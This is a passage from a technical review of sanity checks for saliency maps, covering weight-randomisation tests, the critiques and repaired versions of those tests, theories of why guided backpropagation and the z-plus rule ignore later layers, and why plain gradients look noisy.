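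These results don't refute the corrected finding that guided backpropagation ignores only the later layers. The networks in each comparison also differed in their early layers, and a convolutional layer can learn to respond less to an irrelevant shape. A more direct test would keep one set of convolutional layers and train two sets of final layers on top of it, one for digits and one for shapes. If guided backpropagation ignores the final layers, its maps for both should look alike.

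Yona and Greenfeld also relied on a few example pictures, which they judged by eye. They conclude only that both methods pass the test on these tasks, so it gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient, and that it may be too weak a requirement to separate most existing methods.

### Other measures, networks and data

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the test on Inception and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. They computed Integrated Gradients both in its usual form and without the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline.

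On images, the usual form's SSIM after randomisation was almost twice that of the form without the multiplication. But the Spearman correlation was close to zero for both forms as soon as the last layer was randomised. The usual form therefore looks insensitive to the weights when measured by SSIM, but sensitive when measured by Spearman correlation.

On text, both forms changed after randomisation, with a median cosine similarity near zero. BERT represents each token as a long list of numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the scores over this list to get one score per token. Positive and negative scores partly cancel in the sum, so little of the input's pattern survives. The method for images has no such step, and the outline of the object remains visible.

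They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images, but they base this mainly on comparing SSIM on images with cosine similarity on text. They also computed the Spearman correlation for both, and its median was near zero in each case. Much of the apparent difference may therefore come from using different measures.

The test's result could also depend on how the random weights are drawn. Kokhlikyan and colleagues warn about this but tried only one technique, Xavier initialisation, which adjusts the spread of the random weights to the size of the layer. They also measured infidelity, the squared error between the change in output that a map predicts and the change that actually occurs. For Integrated Gradients on Inception, it rose from 2.8 in the trained network to about 12.7 million partway through the randomisation. They suggest that this is because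 random weights make the network's function less smooth. Larger logits could also explain the rise, because a squared error grows a millionfold if every output grows a thousandfold. A measure that takes the size of the scores into account can therefore change because of the spread of the random weights, rather than because the network has lost what it learned.

The network can affect the test result more than the saliency method does. Padmanabhan and colleagues rated how strongly the maps of three object detectors changed under randomisation, using six visual criteria and 15 detections. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients scored 5. These ratings are subjective, but they show that it is risky to rank two methods after testing them on a single network.

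### Noise lowers the similarity score

The most detailed criticism comes from Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, and it begins with the similarity measures. SSIM depends on the covariance between the two maps, and if that can't be negative, the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so a method that produces pure noise gets nearly the best possible result.

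Noise can hide a method's insensitivity to the weights. Suppose a method draws the same picture for the trained and the random network, with scores that have a variance of 1. Its two maps correlate perfectly. A second method draws the same picture but adds noise with a variance of 3 that changes with the weights. The correlation between its two maps is only 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so it looks much more sensitive to the weights, although the recognisable part of its map is just as insensitive.

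Binder and colleagues prove similar results for the Spearman correlation and the mean squared difference. Before computing the squared difference, they divide each map by the square root of its average squared score, so the expected value for two unrelated maps with a mean of zero is 2. In their experiments, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value.

The plain gradient's noise is part of the true derivative, so when the noise changes, the network's response to small changes in the pixels has changed too. The low similarity between maps from before and after randomisation therefore correctly shows that the gradient depends on the weights. It can't show that a person can learn anything from the map, or that the gradient explains a decision better than a smoother method does.

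### Strong activations survive a random top

The second part of the criticism concerns the order of randomisation. Binder and colleagues write a network partway through the cascading test as

$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the trained lower layers and $g$ for the upper layers with random weights $\theta_R$. Randomising $g$ leaves every activation in $\phi(x)$ exactly as it was, so a unit that responded strongly to a face still does.

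Consider one unit in the first random layer. It adds up the activations below it, each multiplied by a Gaussian weight with mean zero. Divide those activations into a strong group *L* and a weak group *S*, with every strong activation at least *K* times as large as every weak one. Each group's total contribution is then also Gaussian with mean zero, but the strong group's total usually has the larger spread. If the strong group's total is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

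$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right).$$

With ten strong activations of 5 and forty weak ones of 1, this probability is 12%, so the strong group tends to dominate the output for almost any draw of the weights.

To connect activations to maps, Binder and colleagues prove that under several methods, including gradient times input and one family of LRP rules, if one input makes a larger positive contribution to a unit than another, it receives at least as large a score from that unit. Regions with strong activations should therefore stand out in the map both before and after randomisation, so even a method that follows the network closely should produce somewhat similar maps.

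They illustrate this with a VGG-16 in which they randomised the layers above layer 12 five times. The LRP maps still showed a person's hat, the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, while the lake and the grass stayed faint. A map of the summed activations at layer 12 had much the same pattern.

The proofs cover only part of the experimental result. The theorem applies to a single unit, and its bound weakens when there are very many weak activations. With a thousand weak activations instead of forty, the probability in the example rises to 35%. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them low, but they compared only the strongest 5% to 15% of activations with the weakest 10% to 50%, leaving out those in between. Their proofs for the backward step also don't cover guided backpropagation, the method the test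 had done most to discredit.

The argument is more convincing for absolute values than for signed ones. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a strongly active region may count as evidence for the class in one draw and against it in the next. A faithful signed map should show this change in sign, even if the outline of the region remains. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is most misleading when it discards the signs.

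Skip connections are a separate reason why maps can stay similar after randomisation, because they carry activations past the randomised layer unchanged. In a ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the output and found that the 1,000 logits still correlated with their earlier values. The LRP map barely changed, but the network's behaviour had barely changed either, so a large change in the map would have been a mistake. This objection applies mainly to the layer-by-layer test, because the cascading test starts by randomising the layer that produces the logits, which removes most of the connection between the old and new logits.

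### Occlusion tests rank the methods differently

Binder and colleagues had started looking for these flaws because the occlusion test, in which LRP outperformed the plain gradient, gave the opposite ranking to the randomisation test. The occlusion test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions. Guided backpropagation also outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in that test, but it did worse than all three in the randomisation test.

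The two rankings don't have to conflict. Most of these photographs show one main object, so Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies to the occlusion test as well. A map that highlights the object equally for every class will select the right regions, and blurring them will lower the score of the predicted class. Guided backpropagation can therefore be good at finding the object and bad at showing why the network chose one class over another. Occlusion tests on pairs of photographs, where only one photograph in each pair determines the label, would separate these abilities better.

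Occlusion tests have other weaknesses. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a partly blurred photograph is unlike the images the network was built for, and that the result can depend on how the image is altered. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who ran sanity checks on measures of this kind and found them unreliable. Binder and colleagues reply that an occlusion test at least examines the trained network that people will use, rather than maps of a randomised network that nobody would deploy.

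They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank methods that pass. This is sound advice, but the layer-by-layer results are worth keeping, because a yes-or-no result would hide that the guided backpropagation map changes when early layers are randomised and hardly changes when late ones are.

### Two repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test instead of restricting its use. Two of them had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues. Both of their versions of the test avoid leaving trained layers underneath random ones, one by randomising from the bottom up and the other by randomising the whole network at once.

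The first version, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise in the maps. It adds random noise to 50 copies of the input and averages their maps for the trained network. It then does the same for the randomised network and compares the two averages. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this raised the SSIM of the gradient-based methods considerably but hardly changed that of guided backpropagation or the z-plus rule. The original test had therefore favoured the noisy methods, as Binder and colleagues had argued.

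The correction was small, however. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging 50 copies doesn't remove all the noise, but if noise were the main cause of the differences between methods, the gap should have shrunk more. Hedström and colleagues also point out that smoothing changes the map under test. The average over 50 copies is more stable, but a user who looks at a single gradient still sees the noise.

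The second version, Efficient MPRT, gives up similarity altogether. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, takes the fraction $p_i$ of pixels in each bin and computes the entropy

$$\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The entropy is low when most pixels have nearly the same score and high when the scores are spread evenly. The test result is the relative increase in entropy after all weights are randomised. For example, if a trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of three others, its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map fills the four bins equally, its entropy is 1.39, an increase of 47%. Hedström and colleagues expect such an increase because a random network's output probabilities also have higher entropy.

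In this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the best-known results. But no method ranked first across all the networks and datasets, and in some settings a map of random scores ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the epsilon rule of LRP.

The reversal is weak evidence for guided backpropagation, because the entropy does not depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moved a bright patch from a dog to the sky without changing its values, the entropy would stay the same and the test would not detect the change. A map that is noisy to begin with may also have little room to become more complex, so this measure may well put noisy methods at a disadvantage, whereas the original measures favour them.

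Hedström and colleagues checked whether the tests give consistent results. A reliable test should keep its scores and rankings when the input or the weights change slightly, and respond when they change drastically. In 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, Efficient MPRT had the highest reliability score nine times, Smooth MPRT seven times and the original test never. But on ImageNet, the best repaired version led by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard deviations of a similar size. A consistent test also doesn't necessarily measure faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues report that every saliency method changed to some degree under randomisation, so all of them pass the yes-or-no check that Binder and colleagues recommend.

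### What a failure and a pass support

Failing the test shows that a map stays the same when certain weights change. Before drawing any conclusion from a failure, one should check that the result holds when the map's signs are kept, on images with more than one object, and for weights that alter the network's output. Guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the last layer is more reliable than most such results, because theory and direct comparisons between classes also support it.

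Whether failing the randomisation test matters depends on the task. Adebayo and colleagues reject any failing method for debugging, which is too broad if the method is insensitive to only some of the weights. Guided backpropagation can still show which parts of a photograph the convolutional layers respond to, but not why the network chose "cat" over "lynx".

Passing the randomisation test is very weak evidence that a saliency map shows which pixels matter. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and display the output as a map. The map would be the same each time for the same network and would change completely if a single weight changed. It would pass every similarity-based version of the test with an excellent score, despite containing no information about which pixels matter. Yona and Greenfeld's composite images would reveal this, because the experimenter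 knows which object the map should highlight.

### Random weights as a control for other tools

Researchers have begun to apply the same control to tools for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. To judge whether the features are meaningful, researchers often have another language model describe each one, then measure how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

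Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights. An earlier version of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which sounds like a success for the autoencoders. The new title emphasises the weakness of the metrics.

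One possible reason is that even an untrained transformer turns different words into different activations, much as the digit shows through a random gradient. A feature can therefore respond to a single word and be easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing. The result shows that a good score on these metrics isn't evidence that the model learned the features, though a trained model's features may still be meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the autoencoders do better than random baselines.

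## Does one mechanism explain all the insensitive methods?

The later layers of a network hardly affect the maps of guided backpropagation or the z-plus rule, but the two methods have had separate explanations. The theory for guided backpropagation relies on random filters that average out to the image, while the theory for the z-plus rule relies on a chain of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues say that guided backpropagation fails in a different way from the methods their theorem covers. In March 2025, Zheng, Sang and Xu proposed a common explanation in a preprint, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that all these methods drop negative terms during backpropagation, and that the remaining signal increasingly aligns with the activations of each layer it passes through, and eventually with the image.

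Before this explanation was proposed, *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) had already grouped guided backpropagation, the z-plus rule and RectGrad as forms of "positive" backpropagation. It found that all three were about equally insensitive to random weights and that each produced very similar maps for different outputs.

### The negative filtering rule

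RectGrad multiplies each unit's activation by the signal that comes back to it, and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at 90%, which blocks most units. RectGrad then multiplies the result by the image and sets negative values to zero.

To see what the methods share, let $a$ be the activations of one layer, $w_j$ the incoming weights of unit *j* in the layer above, $h_j$ that unit's activation and $r_j$ the signal it receives from above. An ordinary backward pass sends down the sum of $r_jw_j$ over the active units. Without biases, $w_j\cdot a=h_j$ for every active unit, so

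$$a\cdot\sum_j r_jw_j=\sum_j r_jh_j.$$

Active units have positive activations, so dropping a negative signal always raises this sum. Zheng and colleagues define a negative filtering rule as any rule that increases the dot product with $a$ by setting some weights or units to zero. Guided backpropagation drops units with a negative signal, RectGrad drops units whose product $r_jh_j$ is too small, and the z-plus rule (and with it Deep Taylor Decomposition) drops negative weights.

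Guided backpropagation fits this definition exactly, but the other two don't always. RectGrad, for example, also discards weak positive terms, so if three units have products of 5, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 2, the sum falls from 7 to 5.

The z-plus rule fits only without its scaling. Suppose a unit has inputs (3, 2), weights (2, −1) and an incoming signal of 1. The ordinary backward pass sends down (2, −1), whose dot product with the inputs is 4. Dropping the negative weight gives (2, 0) and a dot product of 6. The z-plus rule then shrinks the result to (1.33, 0) to conserve relevance, which brings the dot product back to 4. Zheng and colleagues leave out this scaling because software rescales the map for display anyway. But the scaling factor differs from unit to unit, so rescaling the finished map can't undo it.

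A larger dot product also doesn't guarantee a smaller angle. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and two filters, (2, 1) and (1, 1), receive the signals 1 and −1. The ordinary pass gives (1, 0), which matches the activations. Guided backpropagation gives (2, 1), which has a larger dot product with the activations but a cosine of only 0.89. The definition alone doesn't show that filtering improves alignment, so the explanation needs its two theorems.

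### Two theorems and their assumptions

Theorem 1 concerns a network with one hidden layer and random, isotropic weights, so each filter is equally likely to point in any direction. With enough filters, the map produced by any negative filtering rule approximates the image, once both are scaled to the same length. For guided backpropagation, this extends the recovery theorem of Nie and colleagues, who assumed Gaussian weights. Their proof finds the average active filter by rotating the axes, a step that works for any isotropic distribution.

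For the z-plus rule the theorem needs a qualification. If one averages only the positive weights of active Gaussian filters, pixel *i* of a patch $x$ with no negative values receives an amount proportional to

$$1+\frac{x_i}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

For a patch of 27 values, with one bright and the rest black, this gives 2 for the bright value and 1 for each of the others. The cosine similarity between this result and the patch is only 0.37. A viewer would still see the bright spot, because display software usually rescales the values so that 1 appears black and 2 appears white. Multiplying by the image at the end, as LRP does, also removes the grey background. Much of the picture's resemblance to the input therefore comes from these last steps.

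Theorem 2 describes how alignment carries over from one layer to the next. It assumes that the filters in a layer all have the same length and are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Under these assumptions, a signal exactly parallel to the layer's activations gives a map at least as close to the input as a signal whose entries are independent random draws.

A short calculation shows why. With orthogonal filters of length 1, the map $R=\sum_j r_jw_j$ is exactly as long as the signal $r$ at the active units. Combined with the equation for the dot product, this gives

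$$\cos(R,x)=\cos(r,h)\cdot\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Because the last factor doesn't depend on the signal, turning the signal towards the activations $h$ turns the map towards the input by a proportional amount. For example, suppose the input is (4, 1) and the filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the activations are also (4, 1). The signal (1, −1) gives a map whose cosine with the input is 0.51. Dropping the signal's negative entry raises the cosine to 0.97, and replacing the signal with the activations raises it to 1.

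Zheng and colleagues call the repeated effect "cascade alignment". Filtering in a high layer turns the signal towards that layer's activations, so the next layer down starts with a better signal. This fills a gap in the theory of Nie and colleagues, whose extension to deep networks treats the signal from above as independent noise.

However, the two theorems have incompatible conditions. Theorem 1 requires many more filters than there are weights in each filter, so that random errors average out. Theorem 2 requires no more filters than weights per filter, because a space with n dimensions has at most n mutually orthogonal directions. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so they cannot all be orthogonal. Its deepest convolutional layers have 512 filters with 4,608 weights each, and random filters of that size are almost orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.015.

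Zheng and colleagues measured both conditions in VGG-16. The random network nearly met them, but the trained one had larger cosines between filters and more varied filter lengths. They think this partly explains why maps from the trained network are less aligned with the image.

### Replacing the rule layer by layer

If cascade alignment is real, each additional layer that filters out negative terms should bring the map closer to the input. To test this, Zheng and colleagues applied a modified rule in the top layers of VGG-16 and the ordinary derivative in the rest, then extended the modified rule to lower layers. They used ImageNet validation images and both random and trained weights. The cosine between map and image rose with the number of modified layers for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z-plus rule. Starting the backward pass from a layer's own activations worked better than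 any of the three rules, as Theorem 2 predicts.

This is the best evidence for the theory, because filtering in the high layers improved the result even though the layers below used the true derivative. However, it concerns resemblance to the input rather than insensitivity to the class or the weights. Two maps can each be 60 degrees from the image and 120 degrees from each other. To guarantee a cosine of 0.9 between two maps, both would need a cosine of about 0.975 with the image. The trained VGG-16 is less aligned than the random one, yet its z-plus maps for two different animals were almost identical.

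Alignment can still explain this if it happens early in the backward pass. Once the signals for "cat" and "dog" both align with the activations of some high layer, the layers below process them in much the same way, even if the final map looks little like the photograph. Measuring the angle between signal and activations at each layer would test this more directly than measuring the angle between map and image.

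### Three tests against earlier theories

Zheng and colleagues claim that their theory predicts the behaviour of these methods better than the three earlier ones.

| Theory | Methods covered | Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Guided backpropagation, and DeconvNet with max-pooling | Random filters average out to the image | Small filters in large numbers give a clear picture |
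| Sixt and colleagues | The z-plus rule and its equivalents | Products of non-negative matrices approach rank 1 | Mixing positive and negative relevance restores sensitivity |
| Binder and colleagues | Mainly LRP and gradient times input | Strong activations survive below the randomised layers | Strongly active regions stay visible |
| Zheng and colleagues | Guided backpropagation, RectGrad, the z-plus rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition | Dropping negative terms aligns the signal with the activations | Maps change only if a change of weights breaks the alignment |

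Zheng and colleagues drew the random weights of VGG-16 in three ways: from a Gaussian, from a ring (all directions equally likely, but not Gaussian), and uniformly between −1 and 1 for each weight separately. Uniform weights are not isotropic, because they fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners. The Gaussian and the ring gave similar alignment, while the uniform weights did significantly worse for every rule and gave distorted colours. Nie and colleagues' theorem assumes Gaussian weights, so it doesn't apply to the other two distributions. The good result for the ring therefore extends the older theory without contradicting it, although Zheng and colleagues read that theory as predicting that Gaussian weights would align better than both alternatives.

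The poor result for uniform weights is harder to explain, since Adebayo and colleagues got the same results from uniform weights as from truncated normal ones. They compared the new maps with the trained network's maps, not with the image, so they might have missed a colour distortion. A bug in their code also affected the guided backpropagation maps. Still, Nie and colleagues recovered photographs from networks with truncated Gaussian weights, which aren't exactly isotropic either.

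The lack of isotropy also seems too small to be the cause. An exact calculation for uniform weights and the two-pixel patch (2, 1) gives an average active filter of (0.229, 0.083). This exaggerates the difference between the pixels, but its cosine with the patch is still 0.993. For any two-pixel patch, the average active filter is at most about 7 degrees away from the patch. The error should usually be smaller still with 27 or 4,608 weights, because a weighted sum of many independent numbers is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. Uniform weights also come closer than Gaussian weights to meeting Theorem 2's condition that filters have equal length. For filters with 27 weights, the length varies by about 9% with uniform weights and 14% with Gaussian weights.

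Another difference between the networks is therefore a more likely cause. If the uniform weights had an average even slightly above zero, every filter would share a common component, and in a layer with thousands of inputs this component would soon outweigh the random part. Biases could also be the cause, because the overall size of the weights affects the direction of the map only when the network has biases. Repeating the test with the same mean and variance for all three distributions, and with all biases set to zero, would show whether isotropy matters as much as Zheng and colleagues think.

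Zheng and colleagues next set most weights to zero instead of randomising them. In the fully connected layers they kept only 0.25% of the inputs, and in the convolutional layers only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost much more of the image than they did after randomisation. They say the rank-1 theory implies that no change to the top layers should affect the map, so this result counts against it.

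That reading is stricter than the theorem. The theorem excludes matrices with a zero column or two orthogonal columns, and removing nearly all the weights makes both more likely. Convergence in convolutional layers is also partly local, so the upper layers can still affect the map. Keeping 0.25% of 4,096 inputs leaves about ten units to carry the signal, and most theories would predict a poor picture from so few. The result does refute the broader claim in Sixt and colleagues' abstract that the maps are independent of the later layers' parameters.

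The prediction that the maps change when "alignment breaks" also needs a way to tell in advance which changes will break it. Otherwise, one could explain any result afterwards by saying that alignment broke if the map changed and survived if it didn't. Theorem 2 offers a criterion, since one could measure how close the remaining filters are to being orthogonal and equal in length before computing any map.

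To test the theory of Binder and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass in the trained VGG-16 from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two sets gave clearly different results from a low layer, but the difference in alignment shrank to zero from a high layer. They conclude that strong activations don't determine what the map looks like.

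But the experiment removes strong activations only from the starting layer. The signal still passes through lower layers that have them, and at each step the z-plus rule gives a larger share to more active inputs. Binder and colleagues' argument also concerns trained layers below random ones, whereas here the whole network was trained. For the z-plus rule, the rank-1 theorem would also lead us to expect this result.

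The three tests therefore do not rule out any of the theories, which are partly compatible. Alignment explains why such different rules produce similar pictures. For the z-plus rule, the rank-1 theorem better explains why the maps become nearly identical. The negative filtering rule does not cover DeconvNet, which keeps the signals of inactive units, so DeconvNet still needs the separate explanation based on max-pooling.

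### Does the map show what the network used?

Zheng et al. and Nie et al. agree that a guided map from a random network resembles the image. For a trained network, Nie et al. conclude that the map is unrelated to the network's decision, while Zheng et al. think it shows the input information that the network uses to decide, although it doesn't score the importance of each pixel.

An untrained network is a hard case for both. Its logits depend on the whole image, so in a sense it "uses" every pixel, and a map that shows the whole image is correct. But then seeing an object in a map is no evidence that the network has learned anything about it. Only the missing parts can show the effect of training. In one example from the trained VGG-16, the leaves and branches around a bird disappeared while the bird's edges remained. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from the activations of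 different layers and found that colour was lost in the lower layers and background in the higher ones. This is further evidence against using the word "unrelated".

"Used" is too strong a word, because these methods can highlight a pixel that has no effect on the logit. Suppose two hidden units each copy the value of the same pixel, and the logit adds one and subtracts the other. The two contributions cancel, so the plain gradient for that pixel is zero. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and keeps the positive one, so it highlights the pixel. The z-plus rule can also highlight it if other pixels give the logit a positive value.

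Sarpong and Commey offer a more modest way to settle the dispute. They categorise guided backpropagation's failure of the sanity checks under hidden choices in a method's specification, and argue that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for. On that view, Nie et al. and Zheng et al. are judging the same map against different questions.

The alignment theory also changes how to read the sign of a score. Programmers usually subtract the average colour from a photograph before giving it to a network, so dark pixels become negative numbers. If the map resembles this input, a negative score may mean only that the pixel is dark, not that it counts against the class.

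### Tracing errors and feeding maps back

Zheng and colleagues propose two uses for their theory, one of which is to trace a mistake through the network. They start the backward pass from the activations of successively higher layers and observe which parts of the image disappear. In a photograph of a loupe (a small magnifying glass) that VGG-16 misclassified as a tub, the colours and background faded while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. In another, of sunglasses misclassified as a CD player, the legs of the glasses and a button stood out.

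These explanations are plausible, but they rest on two images, interpreted by people who already knew the network's wrong prediction. A backward pass that starts from activations doesn't involve any class, so the map can't show that the drain counted towards "tub". A simple test would be to paint over the drain and check whether the "tub" logit falls.

The other use is to feed the guided map back into the network as if it were a photograph, after stretching its values to the range of the original. Zheng and colleagues then compare how the features in the last layer contribute to the class score. Write $u$ for the contributions with the photograph and $u^*$ for those with the map. Their measure, key information sufficiency, is

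$$S=1-\frac{\lVert u^*-u\rVert_1}{\lVert u\rVert_1},$$

where the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. If the contributions change from (3, 1, −1) to (2, 1, 0), then S = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means no change, and S becomes negative if the change is larger than the original contributions.

They tested this on a ResNet-18 that classified 92.47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. (The figure caption names ImageNet, but the text and the accuracy suggest CIFAR-10.) The values of S formed one peak above zero, where correct predictions were more common, and another below zero, where errors were more common. The link with accuracy was weaker when they removed the low-scoring pixels from the image given to the network, but it improved when they ranked the pixels by absolute value. That fits their view that negative scores also carry information about the input.

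However, a high S doesn't mean that the map shows the information behind a decision. Even in an untrained network, if the map equals the image up to scale, stretching it recovers the image and S is exactly 1. The link with accuracy may also arise simply because a network that recognises an image easily may also recognise a distorted copy. Feeding the network the output of an edge detector would help to tell these explanations apart. If edges alone separated correct from incorrect predictions as well as the guided map does, the map would add nothing.

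Zheng and colleagues also applied the measure to backdoors, which an attacker plants during training so that the network gives a chosen label whenever a hidden trigger appears. They compared four attacks, each with a success rate above 99%, on 5,000 clean images and 5,000 with a trigger. BadNet, whose trigger is a distinctive new feature, and Dynamic, which varies the trigger's position, fell mostly in the upper peak. InputAware, whose trigger works only with the image it was made for, and WaNet, which warps the whole image, fell in the lower peak.

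They infer that some triggers work on their own while others depend on the surrounding image. The same split could also arise if the guided map preserves a compact trigger better than a slight warp. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks that plant a backdoor and check whether a saliency map finds it. Most of these use BadNet or a variant, so a good score may not carry over to features that are spread across the image or depend on their context.

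## Why the plain gradient looks like noise

The plain gradient responds to the class and to the weights, unlike guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule, but on most photographs it looks like noise. In the gradient map that Smilkov and colleagues show for a photograph of a gazelle, bright pixels are scattered across the picture and only roughly follow the animal. They left open whether the network really depends on those scattered pixels or the derivative at one exact image is a poor measure of importance.

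The speckle comes from the function that the network computes, not from calculation error, because a backward pass computes the derivative exactly, apart from rounding. It is harder to say which parts of the network produce the speckle, and whether a person reading the map should care about those parts.

### Slopes that jump

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches on or off and the maximum in each pooling window stays at the same position, the logit is a linear function of the pixels and the gradient is constant. The gradient can jump when a unit switches or a maximum moves.

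Suppose the logit is a zigzag function of one pixel's value. It rises with a slope of 6 as the value increases by 0.01, falls with a slope of −4 over the next 0.01, and repeats this pattern. A ReLU network can represent this function exactly on any limited range. Over many zigzags, the logit rises by an average of 1 per unit, but the gradient is always 6 or −4, never 1. Two images that differ by 0.01 in this pixel can therefore have gradients of opposite sign for it.

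Smilkov and colleagues found similar fluctuations in Inception v3. They added one sample of Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and followed the gradient along the straight line between the two images. The images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the line correctly. Yet the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed a lot, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that these variations are essentially meaningless and cause the noise in the maps, and asked for further evidence.

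The conjecture can't fully explain the noise. It concerns how one pixel's derivative changes from image to image, while the speckle comes from differences between neighbouring pixels within one image. A linear classifier with random weights has the same gradient for every image, and its map is still pure noise. Averaging gradients over nearby images removes only the noise that differs from one image to the next.

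### Gradients that lose their correlation with depth

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* how depth makes these fluctuations worse. They were studying why very deep networks are hard to train without skip connections, and started with random networks that take a single number as input. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU units, and they computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

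In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative changes by a single output weight whenever the input passes a point where a unit switches on or off. The derivative therefore follows a random walk, and nearby inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. The derivative of a 50-layer network with skip connections was somewhere between a random walk and white noise.

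To calculate the rate, Balduzzi and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over paths through the network. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and nothing otherwise. When the weights are random with mean zero, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have correlated gradients only through the paths that are active for both. Suppose each input activates half the units in each layer and a quarter are active for both. Then each layer halves the share of the first input's active paths that are also active for the second, and after *L* layers the correlation is $1/2^L$.

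A skip connection carries an unchanged copy of the signal past a layer. This copy adds 1 to both the variance and the covariance, while the ordinary branch adds 1 to the variance and only 1/2 to the covariance, so the correlation is multiplied by 1.5/2 = 3/4 at each layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard spread, slows the decay much further by making later branches count for less. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ in deep networks, where β is the weight given to each branch and L is the number of layers.

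| Random network | Correlation | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Skip connections | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.06 | about 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation, β = 1 | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1 for 100 layers with skip connections and batch normalisation. They prove these rates for fully connected networks and find the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

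These rates don't apply directly to the images that Smilkov and colleagues compared. The assumption that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs suits two unrelated images, but a photograph and a barely altered copy share nearly all their active units. If a fraction *q* of the active units stays active in each layer, the same path count gives a correlation of $q^L$ after *L* layers. With *q* = 0.99, the correlation after 16 layers is 0.85. With *q* = 0.95, it is 0.44 after 16 layers and 0.08 after 50. A few switches per layer can therefore change the gradient a lot in a deep network, but the size of the change depends on *q*, which has to be measured. Balduzzi and colleagues also analysed only untrained networks, and they expect the effect to weaken during training.

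### Patterns from pooling and strides

Some of the speckle in a single gradient comes from how the network downsamples the image. Max-pooling passes each backward signal only to the position that held the maximum. If two neighbouring windows, each two units wide, both receive a signal of 4, the gradient passed down may be (4, 0, 0, 4), whereas average pooling would give (2, 2, 2, 2).

A strided convolution, which moves its filter by more than one position at a time, has a similar effect. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. If all its weights are 1 and every position receives a signal of 1, the gradient alternates between 1 and 2 along the row, and in two dimensions this pattern becomes a checkerboard.

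*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured these patterns with a Fourier transform, which separates broad shapes (low frequencies) from fine detail (high frequencies). In ResNet-50, the share of fine detail jumped each time the gradient passed backward through a max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so training isn't the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling made the gradients much smoother. The same happened in VGG-16.

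The grid patterns in the gradient are only partly artifacts. A network with strides of two gives some pixels more influence than their neighbours, and a gradient that shows this is correct. But the pattern reflects the position of the grid rather than the content of the photograph, so it explains little about why the network classified the photograph as "gazelle".

### Noise from the training run

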